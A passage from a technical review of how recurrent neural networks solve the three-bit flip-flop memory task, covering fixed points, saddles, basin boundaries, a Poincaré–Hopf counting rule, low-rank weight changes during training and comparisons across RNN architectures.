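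The theorem makes the result of the pulse-amplitude experiment less surprising. Since a pulse of amplitude 0 leaves the state in the first basin and a pulse of amplitude 1 puts it in the second, some amplitude in between must put it on the boundary of the first basin. From there it will almost always converge to a saddle with one unstable dimension. For one of the 24 transitions, Sussillo and Barak also identified the saddle and found that the state went from the first memory's basin to the second's with no sign of a third in between.

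The 26 fixed points also do not explain the first phase of a switch, because they are fixed only when the input is zero. Sussillo and Barak left the input out because they were interested in the network's long-term behaviour. For another network in the same paper, which produced a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input, they included the input and found fixed points that do not exist without it.

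The same analysis could be applied to a flip-flop network with a pulse held constant. In the single-unit memory with w = 2, described earlier, any input above about 0.53 removes the negative stable point, so a long enough pulse above that level leaves the unit in the positive state. It is not known whether the memories of the 2013 network disappear in the same way during a pulse. If they do, the length of the pulse would matter as well as its amplitude, and the paper does not give the length.

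### Basin boundaries computed directly

Sussillo and Barak inferred the basin boundaries from the saddles rather than computing them. Later researchers have mapped boundaries directly in networks that store one or two bits.

The two-bit networks of Ceni and colleagues closely resemble the 2013 network, with random connections, feedback from the outputs and a trained readout. To check their method, they first designed a two-unit network, whose states all lie on a plane, and ran it from points across that plane. The boundaries between the four basins coincided with the stable manifolds of the saddles. The state had to move only 0.49 from (−1, 1) to reach the basin of (1, 1), but 1.39 to make the reverse switch, so a saddle between two memories can lie much closer to one of them.

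With 500 units, a grid over the whole space is impossible, so Ceni and colleagues covered only the part that the pulses reach. For each memory they did the following:

1. They recorded how pulses displaced the state when it was near that memory.
2. They found the three directions that best described these displacements.
3. They laid a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points along these directions, centred on the memory.
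4. They ran the network without input from each of the 1,728 points and recorded which attractor it reached.

The distance from the memory to the nearest grid point from which the network settled into another attractor estimates the displacement needed for that switch. In a network that performed the task accurately, flipping two bits at once, which the task never requires, needed a significantly larger displacement than flipping one. The estimates are coarse because neighbouring grid points were about 1.6 apart.

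The maps helped explain mistakes. One network had two more stable fixed points than the task needs, and one of these produced the outputs (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1). A visible output error occurred when the state moved from the correct memory into this point's basin. Ceni and colleagues also compared two networks that had performed about equally well in training. One failed when the noise in its units reached a standard deviation of 0.08, and the other failed at 0.14. In the less robust network, the grid showed routes between memories that differ in both bits, and the basins around each memory were less evenly balanced.

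For ReLU networks, the method of Eisenmann and colleagues constructs the saddle's stable manifold piece by piece instead of using the grid. They applied it to a 15-unit network that chooses between two options, but not to a flip-flop network. The two attractors lay about 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to overturn than the other.

Dabholkar and Barak did, with a method that needs no list of saddles. They look for a function ψ of the state that grows at a constant rate λ along every trajectory:

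ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0

Such a function is called a Koopman eigenfunction. If it is continuous near the boundary, it must be zero there. At the saddle the state does not move, so ψ can satisfy the equation only if it is zero. Any other state on the saddle's stable manifold flows towards the saddle, so ψ must approach zero along its path. But the equation makes any nonzero value grow, so ψ must be zero along the whole path. For the one-dimensional system dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at ±1, the function with λ = 1 is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|. It is zero at the unstable point x = 0 and becomes infinite at the attractors.

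No such formula exists for a trained network, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second, deep network to approximate ψ. They first find a few boundary states by binary search. They run the trained network from a point between two attractors, see where it ends up, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. The second network then learns from states sampled around these boundary states.

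A single function can miss part of the boundary. If two bits are independent, for example, a function that depends on only one of them still satisfies the equation. Dabholkar and Barak therefore used two functions for a two-bit network with three gated recurrent units (GRUs, which use gates to control what they keep). Each function captured the boundary for one direction. A three-bit network would presumably need at least three functions.

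Dabholkar and Barak's largest flip-flop network had 64 units and stored one bit. To check the result, they drew randomly bent curves from one attractor to the other, each of which had to cross the boundary. They ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find the true crossing, and the zeros of ψ agreed closely with it. This is good evidence that ψ locates the boundary accurately in the regions the curves passed through, but they give no guarantee that a small error in ψ means a small error in the boundary's position.

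They also used ψ to find the smallest push that would change the memory. In the two-bit network, a push in the direction they found switched the memory, while a push of the same size straight toward the target memory did not. In the 64-unit network, the push they found was shorter than the distance to the boundary along the straight line to the other memory or along any of the curves.

The follow-up UniReps post *Separatrix Locator* replaced ψ with a version that stays between −1 and 1, because a function that becomes infinite at the attractors is hard for a deep network to learn. The new version found the boundary in a one-bit network with two GRUs. In a 668-unit network that other researchers had fitted to recordings from mouse motor cortex, its zeros again agreed closely with the crossings found by simulation.

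## The smallest network that solves the task

Three tanh units are enough for the three-bit flip-flop task if each stores one bit and they do not interact. A few lines of calculation give all the fixed points, basins and switching times of such a network, so it is an exactly solvable version of the fixed-point structure that Sussillo and Barak found in 1,000 dimensions. It also helps explain the counting rule used to show that the 2013 list of fixed points was incomplete.

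### One unit for one bit

The unit is a continuous-time version of the single-unit memory with w = 2 described earlier:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

Time is in units of the time constant, the time in which the leak −x alone would reduce the activity to about 37% of its starting value. Without input, the fixed points satisfy x = 2 tanh(x), so they lie at x = 0 and x ≈ ±1.915. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 at zero and about −0.83 at the other two points. Zero is therefore unstable, and it separates the basins of the other two points, which are stable. A readout of tanh(x)/0.9575 gives outputs of ±1 at the stable points.

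A constant input u adds u to the velocity at every x. Without input, the velocity is negative between −1.915 and 0, and its minimum there is 0.881 − 1.414 = −0.533, at x ≈ −0.881, where tanh²(x) = 1/2. With a positive input below 0.533, the velocity is still negative near this minimum, so the negative stable point and the unstable point both remain, but closer together. They merge at u = 0.533 and disappear above it, leaving only the positive stable point. This is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

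Suppose the unit stores −1, so its state x is at −1.915. A positive pulse of u = 0.5 moves x towards a stable point at −1.10 but never past it, however long the pulse lasts. When the pulse ends, x falls back to −1.915. A pulse above 0.533 can flip the bit, but it has to last until x passes zero. The time this takes is the integral of dx/(−x + 2 tanh(x) + u) from −1.915 to 0.

| Pulse amplitude | Fixed points during the pulse | Shortest pulse that flips the bit |
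|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.10 (stable), −0.67 (unstable), 2.47 (stable) | none |
| 0.6 | 2.58 (stable) | 11.8 time constants |
| 1 | 2.99 (stable) | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.00 (stable) | 1.2 |
| 10 | 12.00 (stable) | 0.2 |

The pulse of 0.6 takes so long because the state slows to a speed of 0.067 near −0.881, where the two fixed points vanished. With a pulse of 1, the lowest speed is 0.467.

A pulse of 1 must last more than 3.08 time constants to switch the bit. If the pulse ends after 3.0, the state has reached about −0.08 and returns to −1.915. If it ends after 3.2, the state has reached about +0.13 and continues to +1.915. A strong pulse switches the bit by removing the old memory state while it lasts. The unstable point at zero matters only when the pulse ends and the original fixed points return, because the bit then depends on which side of zero the state is on.

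The saddle-point account of the 2013 network describes this later phase. A full pulse in that network did not necessarily remove the old memory's stable point. In a network with many units, the input could instead move that point across the border that separates the memories when there is no input. The state would then switch when the pulse ended.

Ceni and colleagues derive the fold threshold for a unit with any self-connection w above 1:

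u* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √((w − 1)/w)

They work in discrete time, but the fold occurs at the same input in discrete and continuous time. The threshold rises from 0.056 for w = 1.2 to 1.303 for w = 3, so a unit with a larger self-connection needs stronger pulses to perform the task. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) shows a similar structure in a single discrete-time neuron with a decay term, where fold bifurcations bound the range with two stable states. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) uses units of this kind in a trainable network, and one parameter of the neuron model determines whether a unit has one stable state or two.

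### Three units for three bits

The three-bit network consists of three such units, each with its own input channel and output. The network is at a fixed point only if every unit is, and each unit has three fixed points, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The Jacobian is diagonal, with an entry of 1 for each unit at zero and −0.83 for each unit at ±1.915, so the number of unstable dimensions equals the number of units at zero. In the table, a stands for 1.915.

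| Position on the cube | Example | Number of points | Unstable dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | (a, a, a) | 8 | 0 |
| Midpoints of edges | (0, a, a) | 12 | 1 |
| Centres of faces | (0, 0, a) | 6 | 2 |
| Centre of the cube | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Later studies use this 27-point grid as the expected answer when they test methods of analysis on the task.

The basins are the eight octants of the space, separated by the planes x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. The stable manifold of the edge point (0, a, a) is the quarter of the plane x₁ = 0 where x₂ and x₃ are both positive. Together, the stable manifolds of the twelve edge points cover all three planes except the axes. Each face centre attracts only the states on half an axis, and the centre of the cube attracts only itself. This agrees with the theorem on basin boundaries described earlier.

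While a pulse of +1 arrives on channel 1, the first unit has one fixed point instead of three. The network then has nine fixed points, and the four stable ones all have the first bit at +1. The four memories with the first bit at −1 no longer exist, and a state that was at one of them moves along an edge of the cube towards the corner at the other end. The other two units do not change, so a single pulse never brings the state near a face centre. Reaching one would take pulses on two channels at once, both ending when their units are close to zero.

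The units do not have to be completely independent. If none of the 27 fixed points is marginally stable, they all survive any sufficiently small change in the weights. The fold threshold determines how large the change can be. Suppose the second unit sends a signal γ tanh(x₂) to the first. Between pulses, the first unit then receives a constant input of ±0.9575γ. If γ exceeds 0.557, the magnitude of this input exceeds the fold threshold of 0.533, and the first unit can no longer hold the opposite sign to the second. Four of the eight memories disappear. If the second and third units both send such a signal, the limit on γ is halved, to about 0.28.

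Ceni and colleagues use a similar two-unit example to warn against judging a network by its behaviour near the origin. Adding a one-way connection between the units does not change the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the origin, but a strong connection reduces the number of attractors from four to two through a fold bifurcation far from the origin.

### Two coupled units for two bits

The two-unit network whose basins Ceni and colleagues mapped has connections in both directions. It follows the discrete rule

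xₜ = tanh(M xₜ₋₁ + 6uₜ)

where M has the rows (3, 3b) and (3b, 3), and b sets the strength of the coupling. Ceni and colleagues note that k units can have up to 3ᵏ fixed points, of which 2ᵏ are stable, one is a repeller at the origin and the rest are saddles. For two units, this makes four memories, four saddles and the repeller.

With b = 0, a pulse flips a bit in a single step. If a unit is at about −1 and receives +1, its next state is tanh(−3 + 6), or about 0.995. If it is already at +1, its next state is tanh(3 + 6), which is almost exactly 1, so the bit stays the same. The pulse has an effective size of 6, more than four times the fold threshold of 1.303 for w = 3, so the fixed point that held the old value does not exist while the pulse is on.

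A positive b favours states in which the two bits agree. As b grows, the basins of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) expand and those of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) shrink. Ceni and colleagues found that the network still performed the task without errors for every b they considered below about 0.47, but that escape from certain fixed points became much slower near this value. This slowing follows from the eigenvalues. A small displacement from (−1, 1) shrinks to at most 13% of its size in one step at b = 0.2, but can keep 93% of its size at b = 0.47. Near the transition, the neighbouring saddles also repel states only slowly. The value at which (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lose their stability, calculated directly from the update rule, is b = 0.479, close to the paper's rounded figure.

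### Excitable connections between attractors

To describe switching between memories, Ceni and colleagues say that one stable point has an excitable connection of amplitude δ to another if some state within a distance δ of the first lies in the basin of the second. The smallest such δ is the excitability threshold. The stable points and their connections form an excitable network attractor, which one can draw as a directed graph. A pulse moves the state along a connection if it carries the state into the next basin.

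In the three-unit network, the threshold is 1.915 for a one-bit change, 2.71 for a two-bit change and 3.32 for a three-bit change. These are the distances from a corner to the nearest face, edge and corner of the neighbouring octants. So for any δ between 1.915 and 2.71, the graph contains exactly the 24 one-bit transitions that the task requires.

In the coupled two-unit network, the gap between the thresholds for wanted and unwanted changes is much smaller. With b = 0.2, the threshold is 1.39 for the hardest one-bit change and 1.42 for the unwanted two-bit change from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The ordinary threshold can make a memory look easier to disturb than it is in practice, because the shortest way out of a basin may run in a direction that no pulse moves the state. Ceni and colleagues therefore also define an input-driven threshold, which considers only the states that the task's pulses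 can reach from the memory.

No two-unit design was found in which moving the saddles made every memory easier or harder to leave, so each bit was given two units. Each pair's recurrent weight matrix has rows (1.1, 4) and (−s, 4), and the pulse enters through the second unit. For s from 0 to about 2.15, the pair has two memories, two saddles and a repeller at the origin. Raising s moves each saddle closer to a memory until the two merge and vanish at about 2.15. With s = 2, all the wanted transitions have a threshold of about 0.83 and the unwanted ones about 1.19.

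Two independent pairs have 5 × 5 = 25 fixed points: four stable points, eight saddles with one unstable dimension, eight with two, four with three, and one repeller. Ceni and colleagues note that the task uses only the four stable points and the eight saddles with one unstable dimension. A three-bit version would have 125 fixed points, including 24 saddles with one unstable dimension, two for each edge of the cube, so the 16 saddles in the 2013 network are not too many for a flip-flop. The number of saddles per edge depends on how the network stores each bit.

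Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also give a general method for building such networks from a graph. It uses one unit for each state, and each connection weight takes one of only four values. For a piecewise-linear activation function, they prove that the network's transitions match the graph's edges and that an arbitrarily small push can trigger them. But their theorem excludes graphs in which two states are connected in both directions, as every pair of neighbouring memories is in the flip-flop task. Even if one could adapt the construction, it would need eight units for three bits, because it does not treat the bits separately.

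### A rule for counting fixed points

The hand-built networks all obey the counting rule applied earlier to the 2013 list, by which fixed points with an even number of unstable dimensions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one:

- One unit: 2 − 1 = 1
- Two units: 4 − 4 + 1 = 1
- Three units: 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1
- Two pairs of units: 4 − 8 + 8 − 4 + 1 = 1

The same holds for any network of the form dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x), with or without constant offsets, if it has no marginally stable fixed points. If U is the number of unstable dimensions of a fixed point, then, summed over all fixed points,

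Σ (−1)ᵁ = 1

This rule follows from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem in four steps:

1. Since tanh is bounded, the term J tanh(x) never exceeds some fixed length. Far enough from the origin, −x is longer, so the velocity points inwards everywhere on a large sphere.
2. For a velocity field that points inwards like this, the theorem determines a sum over the fixed points. In the form given in *Mathematics of the Genome* (2015), the signs of the Jacobian's determinant at all the fixed points add up to (−1)ᴺ, where N is the number of dimensions.
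3. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product, so only negative real eigenvalues can change the sign. A fixed point with U unstable dimensions has N − U stable ones, and complex pairs account for an even number of these. The sign is therefore (−1) to the power N − U.
4. Dividing both sides by (−1)ᴺ gives the rule.

Increasing the weights gradually from zero also shows why the rule holds. With J = 0, the network has a single stable fixed point at the origin, and the sum is 1. As the weights grow, a fold creates or destroys two fixed points at a time, one of each kind, so the sum stays at 1. No fixed point can arrive from far away, because the leak dominates there.

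Networks with other activation functions can obey the same rule. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018) states an equivalent result for units based on max(0, z), and notes that the total number of fixed points is always odd. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (Morrison and Curto, 2018) gives an example with seven fixed points, in which three units strongly inhibit one another. Three of the fixed points are stable and have one active unit each. Another three have two active units and one unstable dimension, and the last has three active units and two unstable dimensions, so the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

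In discrete time, one counts only the real eigenvalues above +1. An eigenvalue below −1 also makes a fixed point unstable, but it does not affect the sum. The rule also requires the network's activity to stay bounded, which is not guaranteed for every trained ReLU network.

The rule is useful for catching mistakes. At b ≈ 0.47, the memories (1, −1) and (−1, 1) collide with the four saddles. A footnote by Ceni and colleagues states that all six points vanish, but that would leave two stable points and a repeller, giving a sum of 3 rather than 1. On the line x₂ = −x₁, the fixed-point equation reduces to x = tanh(3(1 − b)x), which has nonzero solutions for every b below 2/3. The two memories therefore survive as saddles, and the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

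This kind of solution needs at least three units. According to Ceni and colleagues, two tanh units without offsets have at most nine fixed points. By the rule, at most five of these can be stable, which is too few for eight memories.

### What the rule implies for the 2013 network

The sum for the 2013 list is 8 − 16 + 2 = −6 instead of 1, so the list is missing at least seven points, as noted earlier. Errors in classifying the 26 points could not explain this, because each point contributes either 1 or −1, and 26 such terms always have an even sum. An undetected cycle could not explain it either, because the Poincaré–Hopf sum counts only fixed points, as *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics* (2022) emphasises.

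All the fixed points except the origin come in pairs, so there are at least 33 in total if the origin has an even number of unstable dimensions and at least 35 if it has an odd number. The true number could be far higher. The two methods that Katz and Reggia compared found at least 1,170 fixed points in a network of only 64 units.

The three-unit network suggests why a search that starts only from states on the one-bit transitions, as the 2013 search did, would miss these points. Its one-bit transitions run along the edges of the cube, where the two units that do not switch are already at rest. Minimising q from such a state moves only the third unit, so the search can end only at a corner or at the midpoint of an edge. It would find 20 of the 27 fixed points and miss the six face centres and the centre of the cube. The sum over those 20 points would be 8 − 12 = −4.

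The missing points in the 2013 network may be of the same kind. Some support for this comes from a three-bit network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues present as representative of those they trained. It has eight stable points and saddles with one, two and three unstable dimensions, the same four types of point as in the 27-point grid.

Additional fixed points elsewhere cannot destabilize the eight stable points that store the memories or alter the 24 transitions that Sussillo and Barak recorded. But the rule does not exclude further attractors, since a stable point has zero unstable dimensions and so counts as even. If the network has another attractor, it probably lies outside the region that the task uses, because the trained network performed well and the search from 600 visited states did not find it.

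## How training builds the memory states into the weights

The three-unit network stores its bits because each unit excites itself strongly enough to hold its own sign. A trained network starts with random weights, so training has to create this self-excitation. In the 2013 network, it arose through the outputs.

### A change of rank three

With the feedback written out, the equations of Sussillo and Barak's network are

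dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x) + W_FB z + B u

z = W tanh(x)

The random recurrent weights J and the feedback weights W_FB stay fixed, and FORCE changes only the readout weights W. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the network behaves as if its recurrent matrix were J + W_FB W.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can point. The product W_FB W compresses the activities of 1,000 units into three outputs and then spreads these back over the units, so its rank is at most three. Training therefore made a rank-three change to a large random matrix.

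Three steps show how such a change can create a fixed point:

1. Cut the feedback loop and replace the outputs with a constant triple c, such as (1, −1, 1). If this signal is strong enough to quiet the random network's own activity, the state settles at a point x_c, where x_c = J tanh(x_c) + W_FB c.
2. Choose W so that the output at this point equals the signal, W tanh(x_c) = c.
3. Reconnect the outputs. At x_c they supply the same signal as before, so the velocity is still zero. The point x_c is now a fixed point of the complete network, with no outside signal to hold it there.

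The eight memories give eight such conditions on each output, but only four are independent because the memories come in pairs x_c and −x_c. Since each output has 1,000 adjustable weights, many choices of W satisfy all the conditions.

Not all of these choices make the memories stable. Stability depends on what happens to a small error in the feedback signal. The error shifts the state, which shifts the output, which feeds back again. For a single output, the loop gain is the size of the returning error divided by the size of the original one:

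gain = W D (I − J D)⁻¹ W_FB

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of tanh at the memory, 1 − tanh²(x_c). If the gain exceeds 1, errors grow and the memory is unstable. If J is zero, a gain below 1 is enough for stability. If J is not zero, delays within the random network can still produce growing oscillations, so the full test is whether all eigenvalues of the Jacobian, −I + (J + W_FB W)D, have negative real parts.

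A network of two units with J = 0 and one output shows the difference. If the feedback weights are 0.5 and 2 and the memory is the state with output 1, the units sit at 0.5 and 2, with activities of 0.462 and 0.964.

| Readout weights | Output at the memory | Loop gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.04 | 1 | 0.15 | stable |
| 5 and −1.36 | 1 | 1.77 | unstable |

Both readouts reproduce the output exactly. The stable one relies on the second unit, which is nearly saturated and hardly responds to errors. The unstable one relies on the first unit, which still responds strongly to them.

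FORCE deals with this problem by keeping the feedback loop closed during training. The actual output, including its small errors, feeds back into the units while the weights change. If a memory is unstable, the output errors grow, and later weight changes correct them. Sussillo and Abbott fed back the actual output instead of the target for this reason.

The self-exciting unit with w = 2 is the smallest loop of this kind. It has a feedback weight of 1.915 and a readout weight of 1.044, and its loop gain is 2 at zero and 0.17 at the two memories.

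### Training every weight

Most later studies use backpropagation through time, which traces the output error back through all the time steps to find how each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not limit the rank of the total weight change. Sussillo and Barak used a method of this type, Hessian-free optimisation, for the other two tasks in their paper, and their fixed-point analysis worked there too.

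The weight change that matters can still have low rank. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained 256-unit networks on a two-bit flip-flop and two decision tasks, with all the weights free to change. They then split the total change in the recurrent weights into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and added only the largest pieces to the initial network. For flip-flop networks whose recurrent weights started at zero, two pieces were enough to reduce the error to almost zero.

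The flip-flop networks needed more pieces when they started from random weights, and the number rose with the scale g of those weights. Across all three tasks, between 2 and 10 pieces reduced the error to below 5% of its initial value. The low-rank change also depended on the particular random matrix it was trained on. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the initial weights but kept the trained change, performance collapsed unless the initial weights were very weak.

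The form of the gradient explains much of this result. In each step of gradient descent, the weight from unit j to unit i changes in proportion to

aᵢ(t) tanh(xⱼ(t))

summed over all times and trials, where aᵢ(t) measures how much a small push on unit i at time t would affect the error. The rank of the change cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the activity tanh(x) occupies, or the number that a occupies. A task with two or three inputs and outputs tends to keep both numbers small.

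Schuessler and colleagues derived the weight changes exactly for a linear network with one input and one output, trained to turn a constant input into a given output. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first change is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the readout and input vectors. All later changes combine the same two vectors, so the total change never exceeds rank two. If the initial weights are random, the first change still has rank one, although the initial matrix has full rank.

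The first change to the weights links the input to the output but does not create a feedback loop, because the two vectors start out almost perpendicular. A loop requires a nonzero eigenvalue, which the change gains only at second order in training time. This calculation assumes a linear network, which cannot store a bit, so it explains why the change has low rank but not why attractors appear.

### Networks restricted to low rank

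If a low-rank change does most of the work, a network with only low-rank recurrent weights should also be able to perform the task. Such a network is much easier to analyse. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, build the recurrent matrix from K pairs of vectors, m and n:

W_rec = (1/N) Σ m nᵀ

Each pair defines one latent variable, κ, the sum of all activities weighted by n and divided by N. The vector m determines how strongly κ drives each unit. The future of the K latent variables then depends only on their current values and the input. Dinc and colleagues call this system a latent processing unit if suitable weights could make it approximate any dynamics of K variables.

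A rank-two network trained on the two-bit task had four stable fixed points in the plane of its two latent variables. A constant input on the first channel removed two of them, just as a pulse removes half the memory states of the hand-built three-unit network.

With one latent variable and no input or offsets, the equation is

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ)

where τ is the time constant of the units. The loop gain at κ = 0 is ρ = (1/N) Σ nᵢmᵢ, the overlap of the two vectors. Zero is unstable if ρ exceeds 1, so to store a bit at two opposite stable points, training has to make m and n overlap. The trained networks show this overlap. In 100-unit networks, the entries of m and n had zero mean and a positive correlation. In networks trained on the three-bit task, the correlations among m, n and the input weights were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97. Because the input weights share the pattern, a pulse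 pushes the units in the direction that the memory uses.

Training became difficult in large networks, and with 5,000 units it converged only at much lower learning rates. Dinc and colleagues therefore built larger one-bit networks by drawing m and n from a distribution modelled on the trained networks. With units that react in about 1 millisecond, around 1,000 units were enough for a latent variable that changes equally fast. A latent variable that changes over seconds needed about a million.

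A rough calculation gives a similar number, about a million units. For κ to move 1,000 times more slowly than the units, the two terms on the right-hand side must cancel to about one part in 1,000. Random sampling of N units causes errors of about 1/√N, so this precision takes about a million units. Slow movement requires this precision, but storing a bit does not, because a stable fixed point holds the bit indefinitely even if the state returns to that point within milliseconds.

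Dinc and colleagues also tested how well the memories survive changes in m. In the two-bit network, random changes perpendicular to the n vectors left all four memories in place, even with a standard deviation of 0.8. Changes of only 0.1 within the space of the n vectors destroyed all four. Perpendicular changes leave the overlap ρ unchanged, whereas the others alter it directly. Adding units did not protect the memories from direct changes to the overlap, even in networks of 300,000 units.

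*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* follows the overlap during training. Its network has 1,000 units, rank-one recurrent weights and an activation function similar to tanh. If the entries of the weight vectors follow a joint Gaussian distribution and the network is large, the latent variable between pulses obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + ρκ / √(1 + (π/2)s²κ²)

where s² is the mean square of the entries of m. Setting the rate to zero gives two memories at κ = ±√(2(ρ² − 1)/π)/s, which exist only if ρ exceeds 1. Their eigenvalue is −1 + 1/ρ², so they are stable as soon as they appear. For ρ = 2 and s = 1, they lie at ±1.38 and have an eigenvalue of −0.75. Before training, ρ is close to zero, with a typical deviation of 0.03 for 1,000 units.

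The network has four trained vectors: m, n, the input weights and the readout weights. The six overlaps between them and their four mean squares are enough to describe how the network learns. All but three of these ten numbers also affect the output. One of the three is the mean square of n, which helps determine how fast ρ changes but doesn't affect the network's current output.

On the one-bit flip-flop, equations for these ten numbers closely reproduced the error curve of the full network, which has 4,000 trained weights. The entries remained almost perfectly Gaussian, and a standard check of this gave correlations of at least 0.998. The equations no longer matched the network at larger learning rates or with the Adam optimiser, both of which made the distributions less Gaussian.

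The three hidden numbers can also retain information about earlier training. One test simulated the ten equations for 20 networks. Half learned the flip-flop first, and the other half first learned to integrate a stimulus. All 20 then learned the same third task. After a little noise was added, a classifier could still identify the first task from the three hidden numbers, but it did no better than chance with the other seven.

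### The order in which memories appear

Networks with two or more bits need several attractors, and these do not all appear at once. Turner and Barak, in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), trained a rank-two network on two tasks at the same time. Each task required the network to hold one of two values after a pulse, so the pair was in effect a two-bit flip-flop. They mapped the fixed points at several moments during training:

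1. At first the origin was the only stable point, and the network forgot every pulse.
2. One eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix then passed 1. The origin became unstable and a pair of stable points appeared on opposite sides of it.
3. A second eigenvalue passed 1, and shortly afterwards another pair of stable points appeared, which completed the four memories.

The error dropped as each eigenvalue passed 1.

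The rule for counting fixed points may explain why the last pair came slightly late. When the second eigenvalue passes 1, the origin goes from one unstable dimension to two, so its contribution to the sum changes from −1 to +1. Two new saddles appear, contributing −1 each, so the total stays at 1. These saddles become memories only later, when each turns stable and two more saddles appear beside it. As its coupling falls, the two-unit network described earlier goes through the same stages.

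Turner and Barak also trained networks on two to six bits and counted the eigenvalues that had passed 1. The count grew in proportion to the number of bits. This fits the hand-built three-bit network, whose origin has three unstable dimensions. Turner and Barak mapped the fixed points only for two bits, so their results do not establish the order in which the eight memories of a three-bit network appear.

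### Why gradient training favours few attractors

Turner and Barak use the term "simplicity bias" for networks' tendency to form no more dynamical structures than their tasks require. They demonstrated it by changing how two tasks were combined. When each trial used only one task and ignored the other output, the two tasks shared a single pair of stable points. When the unused output had to be zero, the network formed separate attractors for each task.

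In their explanation, once the first attractor exists, activity from both tasks flows towards it. Since the gradient is proportional to the activity, further weight changes mainly affect the dynamics around that attractor. If those changes can remove the remaining error, training ends without creating another attractor. In the full flip-flop task, they cannot remove it because a single state cannot produce two different outputs. Training therefore has to continue until every combination of bits has its own attractor.

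The bias toward shared attractors depends on the network's weights at the start of training. When Turner and Barak retrained networks that already had separate attractors in the setting that allows sharing, the attractors stayed separate, even with added noise. They also found similar sharing in tasks that require oscillations or continuous lines and planes of fixed points, so the tendency is not specific to tasks that store bits.

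In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) study a related tendency, "dynamic collapse", in which training reduces a network's activity to a few dimensions organised around attractors and similar structures. They divide the effect of one gradient step into three operations. The first carries the output errors back through time, the second converts them into weight changes and then into changes in velocity, and the third carries the velocity changes forward to later states. The second operation, which they call K, has low rank and limits the whole process. For a simple RNN, its rank is at most the effective dimension of the inputs plus that of the activity, for the same reason that the gradient has low rank.

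Their experiments did not use the flip-flop. In the first, they trained 500 networks to remember a direction on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. Most of the networks formed a ring of fixed points, whatever the scale of their initial weights. Even at the largest scale, where the initial activity was chaotic, K had an effective rank of only about 7. In a second experiment, they trained 20 GRU networks on four related tasks and found that similar tasks came to use aligned patterns of activity.

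A low-rank K explains why training changes the activity in only a few dimensions, but not why those dimensions contain fixed points, since an oscillation also needs only two dimensions. Turner and Barak's two-bit sequence, in which each new pair of stable points followed a drop in the error, is more specific evidence for the flip-flop. Neither explanation applies directly to the 2013 network, because FORCE does not use gradients through time and the network's design limits the change to rank three.

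In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) used gradient descent to train ten networks on the three-bit task at each of four initial weight scales, from 0.01 to 1.5. A linear formula could perfectly predict the activity of any one of the 40 networks from that of any other. The network they examined in detail had stable points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. These results are strong evidence that ordinary gradient training favours one kind of solution, although training reached other solutions when a penalty was added for resembling earlier networks.

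## Whether different architectures reach the same fixed points

Most of the trained networks described so far have tanh units and no gates, so their fixed points might depend more on those choices than on the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this by training thousands of networks of different designs. They took the idea of a universality class from physics, where very different materials can share certain properties exactly. If all networks trained on the flip-flop task belonged to one such class, researchers could study a simple network, such as the hand-built three-unit one, in place of the others.

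### The 2019 population of networks

The study compared four architectures:

- The vanilla RNN follows the simple rule hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + V uₜ + b).
- The update-gate RNN (UGRNN) computes the same expression as a candidate state c and mixes it with the old state: hₜ = g hₜ₋₁ + (1 − g) c. The gate g has a value between 0 and 1 for each unit, which depends on the current state and input.
- The GRU adds a second gate, which scales the old state before it enters c.
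- The LSTM has a separate cell state, with gates that control what enters it, what stays in it and what reaches the rest of the network.

The networks used one of four architectures, had 64, 128 or 256 units, and used either tanh or ReLU as the activation function f. Training penalised large weights at one of four strengths, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations. For each configuration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for good training settings and then trained 30 networks from different random seeds, making 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, the production of sine waves, and the integration of one of two noisy signals. Flip-flop trials lasted 100 time steps, with a 5% chance of an input flip at each step. All the networks reached a low error.

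### Comparing the geometry of the activity

One comparison asked whether two networks given the same inputs produce similar patterns of activity. Individual units cannot be matched across networks, so the main measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), compares whole patterns:

1. Keep the principal components that account for about 95% of each network's variance.
2. Find the weighted sum of components in each network that gives the highest correlation between the two. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
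3. Average the correlations. The distance between the networks is one minus this average.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives more weight to directions with large variance. If X and Y hold the two networks' activities, with one row per moment, one column per unit and the means subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

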